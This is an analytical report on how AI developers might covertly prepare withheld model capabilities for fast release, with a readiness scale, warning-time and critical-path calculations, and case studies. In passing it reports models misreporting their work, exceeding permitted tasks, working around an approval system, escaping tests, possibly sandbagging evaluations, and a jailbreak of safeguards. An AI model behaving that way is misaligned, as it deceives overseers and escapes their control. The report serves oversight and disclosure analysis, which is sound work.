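# Covert preparation for the quick release of withheld AI capabilities

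## What it means to withhold a capability and to be ready to release it

AI companies do not release everything they build. They withhold some systems because they are unfinished or cost too much to run, and others because they judge them too dangerous for general use. A developer can withhold a system and still prepare it, so that the remaining work takes days instead of months once someone decides to release it. This preparation is covert when the developer hides it from those who monitor the company or are owed disclosure.

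The gap between the models developers have and the models they sell appears to have grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, that the two companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some people at the companies want to keep future models for internal use only. Neither company has announced a general halt to releases (*Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, Exame, 2026), and OpenAI released two new models that same month.

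### From training to users

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. In pre-training, which comes first, the model learns patterns from a large amount of data. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the results, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Mills describes reinforcement learning as one of the techniques behind the recent gains, but also as a source of problems, because more capable models get better at cheating to raise their scores. A model can finish training with a remarkable capability and still be unfit to release to anyone.

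Running a model takes the weights and enough computers. The essay *AI breakout time* explains that the leading companies keep the weights on servers they control, and customers send in requests and get back only the output. A company can therefore release such a model by changing who may send requests, without anything physical leaving the company. This makes the work harder for a monitor, meaning any outsider who tries to learn what a developer is doing.

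Every request uses computing capacity, so a general release to millions of people needs far more of it than a release to fifty. A capability can also depend on using a lot of capacity at once. OpenAI set 10,000 agents (copies of a model that work through a task with software tools) to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A company might be able to do that once, for itself, long before it could offer it to customers.

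Safeguards limit what users can do with a model. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, add classifiers (separate programs that check requests or answers and block the dangerous ones), restrict who gets access, and monitor use. Since much of this sits outside the weights, developers can release one model in several forms. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), but Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards and only verified organisations can buy it. Researchers inside the companies often test "helpful-only" versions that lack the public guardrails altogether, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. So the unprotected form of a capability will often exist before the protected one, and releasing it without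 safeguards is likely to be quicker.

### Withheld capability, deployable form, time to release

A *withheld capability* is something a developer's AI system can do, or could do after further work of a known kind, that the developer does not offer to outsiders. This includes a capability that needs one more run of a familiar type of training, but not one that needs a discovery nobody has made.

A capability is in *deployable form* when its intended users can rely on it, with the model, the computing capacity and any required safeguards in place. Finishing training is not enough. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training (alignment means making a model behave as its developer intends). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into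 research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The *time to release* is the time between deciding to release a withheld capability and releasing it, given the preparation already done. It can shrink without anyone deciding anything, because staff finish parts of the work. It can also grow. After a new model learned to work around an approval system, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and rebuilt the safety system, which presumably delayed any release.

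A related idea in arms control is breakout time, which is how long a party needs to obtain a prohibited weapon once it decides to. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep this at a year or more. *AI breakout time* applies the idea to AI, defining it as the time a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted capabilities to gravely dangerous ones, and argues for at least two to three years. A developer with a withheld capability has already done most or all of that work, and what remains is largely testing, protecting and serving the model. Estimates of breakout time in years therefore offer little reassurance about a capability that already exists.

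### Release to whom

"Release" covers several events, and each needs its own preparation. Release to the public is the most demanding because the number and variety of users jump at once, and some of them will try to make the model do harm. 日本時事新聞 reports that at this stage OpenAI adds further alignment and safety evaluations, automated attacks on the safeguards, a published report of the results and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders. The company also needs enough servers to meet demand.

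Release to selected partners replaces part of this with vetting. OpenAI runs two such programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, and counts restricted access as a safeguard in itself. A developer preparing this kind of release needs a list of approved organisations and a way to check them, but it needs far less capacity.

The least demanding case is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use a model before or instead of release. At OpenAI, a model at this stage can access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. The company first tests the model's alignment and how easily it can monitor the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal systems can receive powers no customer gets, such as the ability to launch training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About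 Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead defines internal deployment to include any model that does privileged work such as AI research inside the company, even if outsiders can buy it too. That definition suits the paper's purpose, which is disclosure, but only the models that outsiders cannot use matter for timing a release.

Government-only use is probably close to this end. There are few users and the government can vet them itself, though it may want to run the model on its own machines and have some safeguards turned off.

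The time to release a single capability can therefore differ between groups of users. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose first version went into internal use on 24 February 2026 and had not reached the public four months later. During those months, the time to release was zero for Anthropic's staff and unknown but positive for the public.

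### Ordinary secrecy, declared readiness and covert preparation

Most secrecy in a technology company is legitimate. Charnock and colleagues point out that figures on how a developer divides its computing capacity could reveal a new training run to competitors well before release, and that details of safeguards could help people (or misaligned models) evade them. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties in confidence. This seems feasible for most of what they list. If it works, the need to keep a secret from rivals is a poor reason to keep it from a regulator.

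Being ready to release a capability is not wrong either. A developer that builds and tests its safeguards early shortens its time to release, and it would be perverse to discourage that. Readiness is declared when the developer also tells the people concerned how soon it could release. If they know it could release within a week, they may still worry, but they have not been misled and can plan on a week.

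Preparation counts as covert when a developer hides it from someone who is owed the information or who relies on the developer's restraint.

The first case is a company that has made no pledge. It finishes a model, reserves servers and prepares the launch without telling anyone. Unless the law requires otherwise, this is ordinary commercial secrecy, however fast the release. But the company may have legal duties, and it can be hard to say what they are. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report to a state office on the risks of internal use, but Transformer found no minimum requirements for what the reports contain. In Europe, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment.

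A company's public pledge can affect whether its preparation counts as covert, even where no law applies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy models that reach its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a company with such a pledge quietly builds the classifiers it will need, it is acting consistently with the pledge. If it quietly signs up users and sets aside servers for a version without classifiers, it is preparing covertly. It has kept to the letter of its pledge because it has deployed nothing, but anyone who took the pledge as assurance that no unprotected release was near has been relying on something false.

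Courts may soon have to consider how much weight such assurances carry. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards and deliberately left protections off models during training and experiments. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports. The suit concerns a cyberattack by escaped test models, not hidden preparation for release, but it bears on whether a company is legally responsible for what its statements led the public to believe.

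The clearest case is a state bound by a treaty. No such treaty is in force for AI, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that would halt dangerous advances in capability. Under such an agreement, each party holds back because the others do. A state that secretly readies a withheld capability deceives the parties who relied on its restraint, and very likely breaks a duty to declare the work. This is true even if it never releases the capability, because the other parties decided how cautious to be based on a false estimate of how much time they had.

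### The warning-time calculation

*Warning time* is the time left before release when the monitor finds out. With both periods counted from the decision to release, the calculation is one subtraction:

warning time = time to release − delay before the monitor notices

Suppose a capability would need 77 days of work after the developer decides to release it, a figure built up from the separate steps later in this report. If the monitor notices 14 days after the decision, it has 77 − 14 = 63 days to act. If the developer secretly does most of the work beforehand, so that only 7 days of work remain at the decision, the same monitor has 7 − 14 = −7 days, which means the release comes a week before it notices. A monitor that doesn't know about the preparation will still believe it would have 63 days, so its estimate is 70 days too high.

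Detecting the preparation itself gives a monitor far more warning than working faster does, because advance preparation reduces warning only to the extent that it goes unseen. If the monitor misses the preparation, cutting its delay from 14 days to 1 still gives it only 6 days' warning, since the final steps take 7. Suppose instead that the advance work takes the same 70 days it would have taken after the decision, and the monitor notices it 14 days in. At least 56 days of preparation and 7 days of final steps remain, so the monitor has at least 63 days' warning, as much as it would have had without advance preparation.

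The monitor's delay may be longer than fourteen days. Transformer reported that OpenAI apparently took at least ten weeks to disclose that an unreleased model had posted its benchmark results on a public website, against instructions. This was a safety incident rather than preparation for a release, so it is only a rough guide. But a monitor that relied on such slow disclosures would have a delay of 70 days, and would get one week's warning of a release even if nobody had prepared for it.

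The subtraction treats both quantities as known, but in practice each is a range, and the monitor may never notice. It also has to be done separately for each kind of release, because a reassuring result for public release doesn't imply one for use by the developer alone.

### Who needs the warning

Regulators need time to ask questions and, where they have the power, to impose conditions before users gain access. Without that power, more warning helps little. Transformer notes that the California official who reviews the reports on internal use can only refer a worrying one to the Attorney General.

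Developers care whether their rivals are secretly preparing to release withheld capabilities because restraint costs money. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that AI may soon need a slowdown that no laboratory can afford to begin alone. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that its pause in training that autumn had hurt its competitive position, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The company has since published a measure of its models' progress, but the figures come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. A developer in this position that suspects a competitor of secret preparation has a reason to hurry its own release, even if the suspicion is wrong.

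A pause is tolerable to its parties because they expect warning of a breach. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops certain work, and the other developers, once notified, stop related work too. Each gives up progress in reliance on what the others report. If a breach would be discovered months before it benefited the developer responsible, the others can wait for evidence of one before they respond. If they would learn of it only a week before, or only afterwards, they are tempted to prepare in secret too.

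Most of the people exposed to misuse are outside these arrangements. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* observes that a model that helps defenders find software flaws could also help an attacker exploit them. With two months' notice, a hospital or water company might fix many of the flaws such a model would find. Withdrawing the model after its release would protect them less, because others may already have distilled it, meaning they used its answers to train a model of their own that lacks the safeguards.

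Some of these people would gain from a faster public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap between internal and public models concentrates power and leaves society less able to react. It tentatively concludes that developers should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use, though it concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. On that view, the most worrying preparation is for use by the developer alone, which is also the kind that takes the least time.

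## Establishing what is withheld and how finished it is

Before estimating how long a release would take, an assessor needs an inventory of what the developer could release. It should list capabilities rather than models, because the public may already have some of a model's abilities while the developer withholds others. Each entry records what the system can do, which version of the model does it, who can use it now, and what work remains before another group could use it.

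### Four states of a withheld capability

In the simplest case, the developer has finished a model but keeps it internal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its published report on the model's tests, describes such a case. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff an early version. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Anthropic decided against general release and gave a small number of partners access for defensive work. A footnote adds that the company's safety policy did not require this decision, so Anthropic could presumably have reversed it without breaking the policy, which is worth recording in the entry.

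A developer can also release a model but reserve its full capability for vetted users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* reports that the two also have the same published specifications, including price. The 5.2 versions that followed also share one model and differ in their safeguards.

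Anthropic withholds from the public Fable 5's ability to exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. When the model's classifiers block a request as a possible cybersecurity danger, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who slips slightly past them still gets nothing dangerous. An inventory organised by model name would list Fable 5 as released and omit this ability, although the public is already using the weights that have it.

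In the third state, the developer shelves a model but can keep its base, the trained weights from which further training can start. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) likewise attributes the decision to safety standards. OpenAI therefore withheld the model because of its conduct, not a lack of ability. Cancelling a release doesn't delete the weights, and a base is expensive to replace, so an assessor should assume that OpenAI still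 has it unless the company shows otherwise.

OpenAI has since published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the 6.1 series, and then released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came nearly two months after GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled, but does not say whether the two models share a base. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls GPT-6.2 Astra a "new frontier model", which could be true either way. If OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra by training the 6.1 base further, much of the shelved capability has reached the public under another name. If it used a different base, GPT-6.1 Astra may still be shelved.

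There is weak evidence for a shared base. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception". The fault resembles the one that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but models that one company trains by similar methods could easily share a fault without sharing a base. An assessor with access to the company should ask whether the models share one.

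In the remaining state, the developer knows a method but has not run it at scale. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). During the pause, no model had whatever abilities the run would have added, but those abilities still belonged in an inventory because OpenAI knew the method and had only to complete the run. Such an entry is a forecast, and it becomes less reliable the further the planned run exceeds the largest one the developer has finished.

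### A readiness scale

Engineers have a standard scale for how finished a technology is, called technology readiness levels. The National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels* traces it to NASA in the 1980s, when it had seven levels; NASA later expanded it to nine. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) describes all nine. At level 1 scientists have observed the basic principles, and at level 3 they have a proof of concept. At level 5 engineers have tested components in a realistic environment. Level 7 requires a prototype in space, level 8 a finished system that has passed its tests, and level 9 a system that has flown successful missions. GAO, the US government's audit office, notes in *Appendix VIII* that some organisations tailor the definitions to their own products.

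In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues adapted the scale to machine learning. Their version runs from level 0, where the work is theoretical, to level 9, where the system is in use and its owners monitor it. A project must pass a review to move up a level. A system gets the level of its least ready part, so excellent software with unreliable data has a low level. If the owners change a deployed system, it drops back to level 7 (integration with other systems) or lower.

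Both scales start too early for this purpose, because a withheld capability needs no new discovery. They also give a technology a single level, whereas a capability's readiness differs between groups of users. The adaptation below has six levels, and the assessor applies it separately to each group. Its first three levels correspond roughly to NASA's levels 3 to 6, and its last two to NASA's levels 8 and 9.

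| Level | What has happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Method known | The method has worked in smaller runs, but nobody has run it at the size needed | Results of the smaller runs; a plan and budget for the large one |
| 2. Capability seen | A trained model shows the capability at least some of the time | Test results for an identified version of the model |
| 3. Capability dependable | The model does the task reliably in realistic conditions and reports accurately on its work | Repeated trials on real tasks, with records of the failures |
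| 4. Safeguards tested | The developer has built the protections this group requires and tested them on this version | Results of attempts to defeat the safeguards, preferably by outsiders |
| 5. Ready | The model, safeguards and computing capacity have worked together in a trial, and only the decision remains | Trial records, a completed safety review and proof of capacity |
| 6. In use | The intended users rely on the capability | Usage records and users' own accounts |

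Level 5 is deployable form, as defined above. The protections at level 4 depend on the group. For staff, they may consist mainly of checks on the model's own behaviour. For example, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation, comparable to Anthropic's 24-hour review, that can block internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models. A dated record that a model passed such a check would be good evidence that it had reached level 4.

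OpenAI's planned training run was at level 1 during the hold. GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to place. OpenAI had probably done much of the work on capacity, since the launch was due in October, but a model that misreports its own actions isn't dependable. Its least ready part therefore puts it at level 2 for the public, though one could reasonably argue for level 3 on narrow tasks where a person checks every step. Mythos Preview was at level 6 for Anthropic's staff from the day they began using it, and later for the partners. It was at about level 3 for the public, since Anthropic wrote that it was still developing the safeguards needed for general release.

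The full cybersecurity capability of Mythos 5 is also at level 6 for partners and about level 3 for the public, because the safeguards on Fable 5 block that capability rather than make it safe to offer. The public level is misleadingly low, since Anthropic already serves the same model to the public. If Anthropic were willing to release the capability without safeguards, the remaining parts would already be in place and the capability would be at level 5.

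An assessor should therefore place every entry twice, once with the safeguards the group requires and once without them. A large difference between the two placements means the developer is withholding the capability from that group more by choice than because work remains. Mythos 5 has a large difference, but GPT-6.1 Astra does not, because its fault is in the model and removing safeguards would not make it dependable.

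The levels don't measure time. Mankins gives a rough cost for reaching each of NASA's levels, and level 8 is typically the most expensive. For large AI models the expensive part, training, probably comes earlier, so a developer may be able to take a capability from level 3 to level 6 for a small group quite cheaply. Developers can also skip levels, and Lavin and colleagues observe that industry teams commonly go straight to deployment.

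A level also applies only to the version the testers examined. When Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in June 2026, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards as well as the old ones. If OpenAI trains the GPT-6.1 base further, the September results will no longer be a reliable guide to the model's faults or abilities.

### Why the inventory can be wrong

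Tests can understate what a model can do, and testers can disagree about the same model. In thezvi's account of the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI's biological tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, with a slight decline on some. Two outside evaluators also tested the model's biological capabilities. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute placed the model at the frontier, while the evaluator Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

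The cybersecurity results may be compatible, since GPT-6 Astra was already very strong. The biological ones are harder to reconcile. thezvi's best guess is that the model detected the tests and did worse on them, deliberately or not, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI did find that the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of evaluation awareness, meaning that it distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But the disagreement could instead come from evaluators using different tasks, or from some being better than others at getting good work out of a model.

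The assessor doesn't have to settle this to fill in the inventory. If one competent tester gets a model to do something, the model can do it, even if another tester fails. The entry should therefore record the best credible result instead of the average. The main exception is a score the model got by cheating or by having seen the answers in training, so the assessor needs to check the model's work as well as its score.

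Test results also depend on which version the testers had. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos Preview with safeguards on, and used a helpful-only version for some analyses of severe risks. A test with safeguards on measures what users can get, which may be much less than what the model can do. Even with both kinds of test, Anthropic was unsure of some results. It concluded that Mythos Preview could not yet compress two years of AI progress into one, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

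An assessor's correct entry can go out of date as tools improve. InfoQ reports that a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. These figures reflect the scanning effort as well as the model, and don't show how much each contributed. Still, a developer that had tried the model on only a few programs would have learned that it could find flaws, but might not have realized that it could find thousands.

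Later training can add abilities too, and models are getting better at doing that training. One of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra measures whether it can improve a trained model on a given task within a fixed budget. Another measures how much it can speed up training a small model from scratch, and thezvi calls the latest result a huge jump. OpenAI classed the model as "High" for AI self-improvement, the first it has released at that level. Success with small models may not carry over to the largest training runs, but if it does, entries at levels 1 and 2 will rise sooner than one would expect from a developer's past pace.

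Finally, users may regain access to a capability that safeguards suppress. Within days of Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic describes this as routine defensive work that exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and says its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, the most serious kind of attack, in which a single technique unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one, according to InfoQ, and the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in early testing. Anthropic thinks that full robustness is probably impossible for any model.

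Resistance to such attacks can also decline from one version to the next. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, but then found regressions in the GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse, which thezvi says only partly solved the problem. An inventory should therefore count a suppressed capability as one the model has, and record the safeguards separately.

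### A capability nobody has looked for

Suppose a model has been public for a year and nobody, including its developer, has ever tried to get it to do a certain dangerous thing. The scale has no place for this possible capability, because level 2 requires that somebody has seen it. But if the model has it, the public may already be able to use it, and the time to release is zero.

The problem comes from the original scale's assumption that an untested technology isn't ready. This holds for spacecraft parts, because testing is part of making them ready to fly. But a model can acquire an ability in training without anyone intending it, and a user may then need only to ask for it. For AI, a low level can therefore mean that much work remains or only that nobody has checked whether the model has the ability.

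Something similar happened after the Amazon report. Anthropic checked whether other models could produce the exploit demonstration that had caused alarm when Fable 5 produced it. Every model it tried could, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Somebody may have known this already, but an inventory based on the obvious tests could easily have omitted this ability for Haiku 4.5, which had no comparable reputation for cybersecurity.

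An assessor can place an untested capability on the scale by recording two levels, the highest that the evidence supports and the highest the capability could reach if the model turned out to have it. For a public model, the second level is 6 unless existing safeguards block the capability. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the second level would be no higher than 2 for the public, because the model's known faults would remain. This is a reason to test public models first, even though unreleased models are usually more capable.

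An assessor can't test everything that nobody has tried, so they have to choose the few things that would matter most. A long period of public use is some evidence that an ability is absent, since many users have had the chance to stumble on it. That evidence is weak when the ability is dangerous, because a user who finds it may have good reason to keep quiet.

An untested capability isn't necessarily a withheld one. A developer that doesn't know about a capability hasn't decided to withhold it and can't be secretly preparing to release it. That doesn't apply to a developer that suspects the capability exists and avoids testing for it so that it has nothing to disclose. Test results alone won't distinguish the two cases, so the assessor should also ask which tests the developer considered and decided not to run.

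## Timing the steps to release

To release a withheld model, a developer still has to finish training it, test what it can do, build safeguards, let outsiders test the result, set up enough computing capacity, approve the release and roll the model out. The time to release depends on how long each step takes and how many steps can happen at once.

### Which steps must follow one another

Developers start the other steps to release before training ends by working on snapshots, which are copies of the model saved during training. Anthropic ran its slowest tests of Claude Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot. These included sessions in which experts probed the model's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons, and trials that measured how much it helped people with dangerous biological tasks. Anthropic then compared the snapshots on quick automated tests and concluded that the earlier one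 was about as capable in the ways that mattered. Because training changes the model, there is still some doubt about whether results from a snapshot hold for the final version. Anthropic also found oversights late in its evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model, so the timetable probably had little slack.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise allows for risk assessment during development and after deployment. The tests may also be getting faster. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led this work at OpenAI, said automation had helped the company find a good balance. Faster tests aren't necessarily worse, but an assessor who assumes a new model's tests will take as long as an older model's could easily overestimate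 the time to release.

Safeguards are harder to place in the order. Refusal training is part of training the model, so the developer can't finish it before the model, but it can build classifiers early or reuse old ones. Anthropic protected Mythos Preview against biological misuse with classifiers it had recently developed. A crude classifier is quicker to build than an accurate one, because the developer can simply block more. When Anthropic revised the Fable 5 classifier in June 2026, it accepted that the new version would interrupt more harmless coding work.

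Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI applied the stricter standard to GPT-6 Astra before determining which threshold the model met. It paused any work on the model that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI went further and argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This would move some of the approval work from the end of the process into training.

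Outsiders can test a model's capabilities as soon as they have a working snapshot, but they can't test its safeguards until the developer has built them. These tests vary greatly in length. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would catch them. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra the day after signing, so a finished assessment of this kind is evidently not a condition of release. If it were, outside testing could easily be the longest step.

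Capacity depends least on the other steps. A developer can buy, rent or reassign servers while the model is still in training, if it knows roughly how much computing each request will need. Safeguards affect that figure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers. At that rate, servers that could handle 120 requests without monitoring could handle only 100 with it. The estimate comes from OpenAI's own training and testing, and the amount added by monitoring a public service may be quite different.

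A developer can also release a model before it has enough servers to meet unrestricted demand, if it rations use. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July, most subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and after that they needed credits. Anthropic may have had other reasons for this, but similar limits would reduce the number of servers needed at launch.

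Approval comes near the end because the people who approve a release need the test results. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the model affects the company's assessment of risk. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Governments may also want to be involved. Anthropic promised in June to give US government partners earlier access to its most capable models so they could test the models and safeguards before a broad release.

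OpenAI's three stages, separated by safety reviews, are a documented example of steps in a fixed order. In research, where the company is less sure of the model's alignment, it relies heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what the model can reach. Once the model has wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding systems matter more. Evidence that justifies internal use is therefore not enough to justify public release, and an assessor shouldn't treat a passed internal review as most of the approval needed for public release.

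Still, many of these steps can overlap without changing their order. Staff can use a model internally while other teams build the public safeguards, and their use helps with testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment with the company's internal coding traffic. OpenAI also sets the stages itself and says they slow its releases, so it would have a reason to shorten them if it were in a hurry.

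### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a model that needs one more round of training before public release. The durations below are illustrative assumptions, not estimates for any company.

| Step | Assumed days | What it must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Final training | 14 | Nothing |
| Capability tests | 14 | Final training |
| Building safeguards | 28 | Capability tests, which show what to block |
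| Outside testing | 14 | Building safeguards |
| Approval | 7 | Outside testing |
| Serving capacity | 35 | Nothing, so it runs in parallel |

The first five steps form a chain that takes 14 + 14 + 28 + 14 + 7 = 77 days. The developer starts on capacity on the first day and finishes it on day 35, well before it needs the servers. Rollout begins on day 77, and the example doesn't count the time needed to reach every user. In general,

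time to release = the longer of (the remaining chain) and (the remaining capacity work)

Project planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path. Work outside it can run late without delaying the project. Here the developer could start on capacity as much as 77 − 35 = 42 days late and still release on time.

If the developer does some of the work before it decides to release, that work drops out of the calculation.

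| Work finished before the decision | Remaining chain | Remaining capacity work | Time to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 days | 35 days | 77 days |
| Capacity only | 77 days | 0 days | 77 days |
| Everything except capacity and approval | 7 days | 35 days | 35 days |
| Everything except approval | 7 days | 0 days | 7 days |

Preparing server capacity alone saves no time, because the developer would still have to wait for the other work. If it has already trained, tested and protected the model, release takes 35 days because the servers aren't ready. Preparing the servers too saves 28 of those days and leaves only the week of approval. The time saved by each piece of preparation therefore depends on what else the developer has already done, so an assessor can't simply add up the days that each piece would save on its own.

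The 35-day result also assumes that the approvers can work while engineers are still installing servers. If the approvers insisted on a full trial of the finished service first, approval would have to wait until the servers were installed, and the total would be 42 days.

The 77-day chain is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that none of the first five steps overlap. Suppose the developer tests snapshots during training and starts on the safeguards on the first day, using what it learned from earlier models. Training and tests would be over by day 14, the safeguards would be ready on day 28, outside testing would end on day 42 and approval on day 49. The developer would have finished sooner only by organising the work differently, without preparing anything in advance or hiding anything. A monitor that assumed 77 days would have overestimated its warning by 28 days.

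In another respect, the example is optimistic because every step succeeds the first time. If outside testers broke the safeguards so badly that the developer had to rebuild and retest them from the start, this would add 28 + 14 = 42 days, for a total of 119. Smaller repairs would take less time. Even without repairs, if the approvers required an outside assessment as long as Apollo's, about 120 days instead of 14, the total would be about 183 days.

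An assessor will rarely know these durations to within a few days. Writing down the chain with a low and a high figure for each step is still worthwhile, because the total may depend heavily on some figures and hardly at all on others. In this example, whether capacity takes 20 days or 70 makes no difference to an unprepared developer's total time, but it makes a difference of 50 days for a developer that has only capacity and approval left to complete.

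### How long real releases have taken

Several recent events have public start and end dates.

| Event | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from internal use to announced partner access | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 42 |
| From that announcement to the release of Fable 5 | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 63 |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | 12 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, from the finding that it might be Critical to release | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 27 |
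| OpenAI's pause in frontier training | 20 September 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 11 |
| GPT-2, from announcement to release of the full model | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 |

The time to release starts with a decision to release, and none of these intervals is known to start there. They also mix technical work with deliberate restraint, government orders and commercial timing. They are therefore neither minimum nor typical times, and averaging them would be meaningless. Still, some show how long a particular step took, or that two steps overlapped.

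Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview into general internal use on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review. It ran most of its published tests on the final snapshot, which did not yet exist when staff began using the model. By 7 April, when Anthropic published the system card, it had offered the model to partners. Anthropic therefore needed at most 42 days to get from internal use to a restricted release, and partners may have had access before the announcement. Anthropic may have spent much of that time deciding what to do with a model whose abilities had surprised it.

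Adding the next 63 days gives 105 days from the first internal use of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5. This is how long Anthropic took to bring a model of this general class to the public. It is probably not the release time of a single dangerous model, because Fable 5 is probably new. In April Anthropic wrote that it was developing the next generation of general-access models and the safeguards they would need, and in June it called Fable 5 and Mythos 5 its newest models. Anthropic may have built the model underlying both from the same base as Mythos Preview or from a different one. In either case, the 105 days probably include further training.

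Even that is generous, because on 9 June the public still didn't have the offensive cybersecurity ability that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

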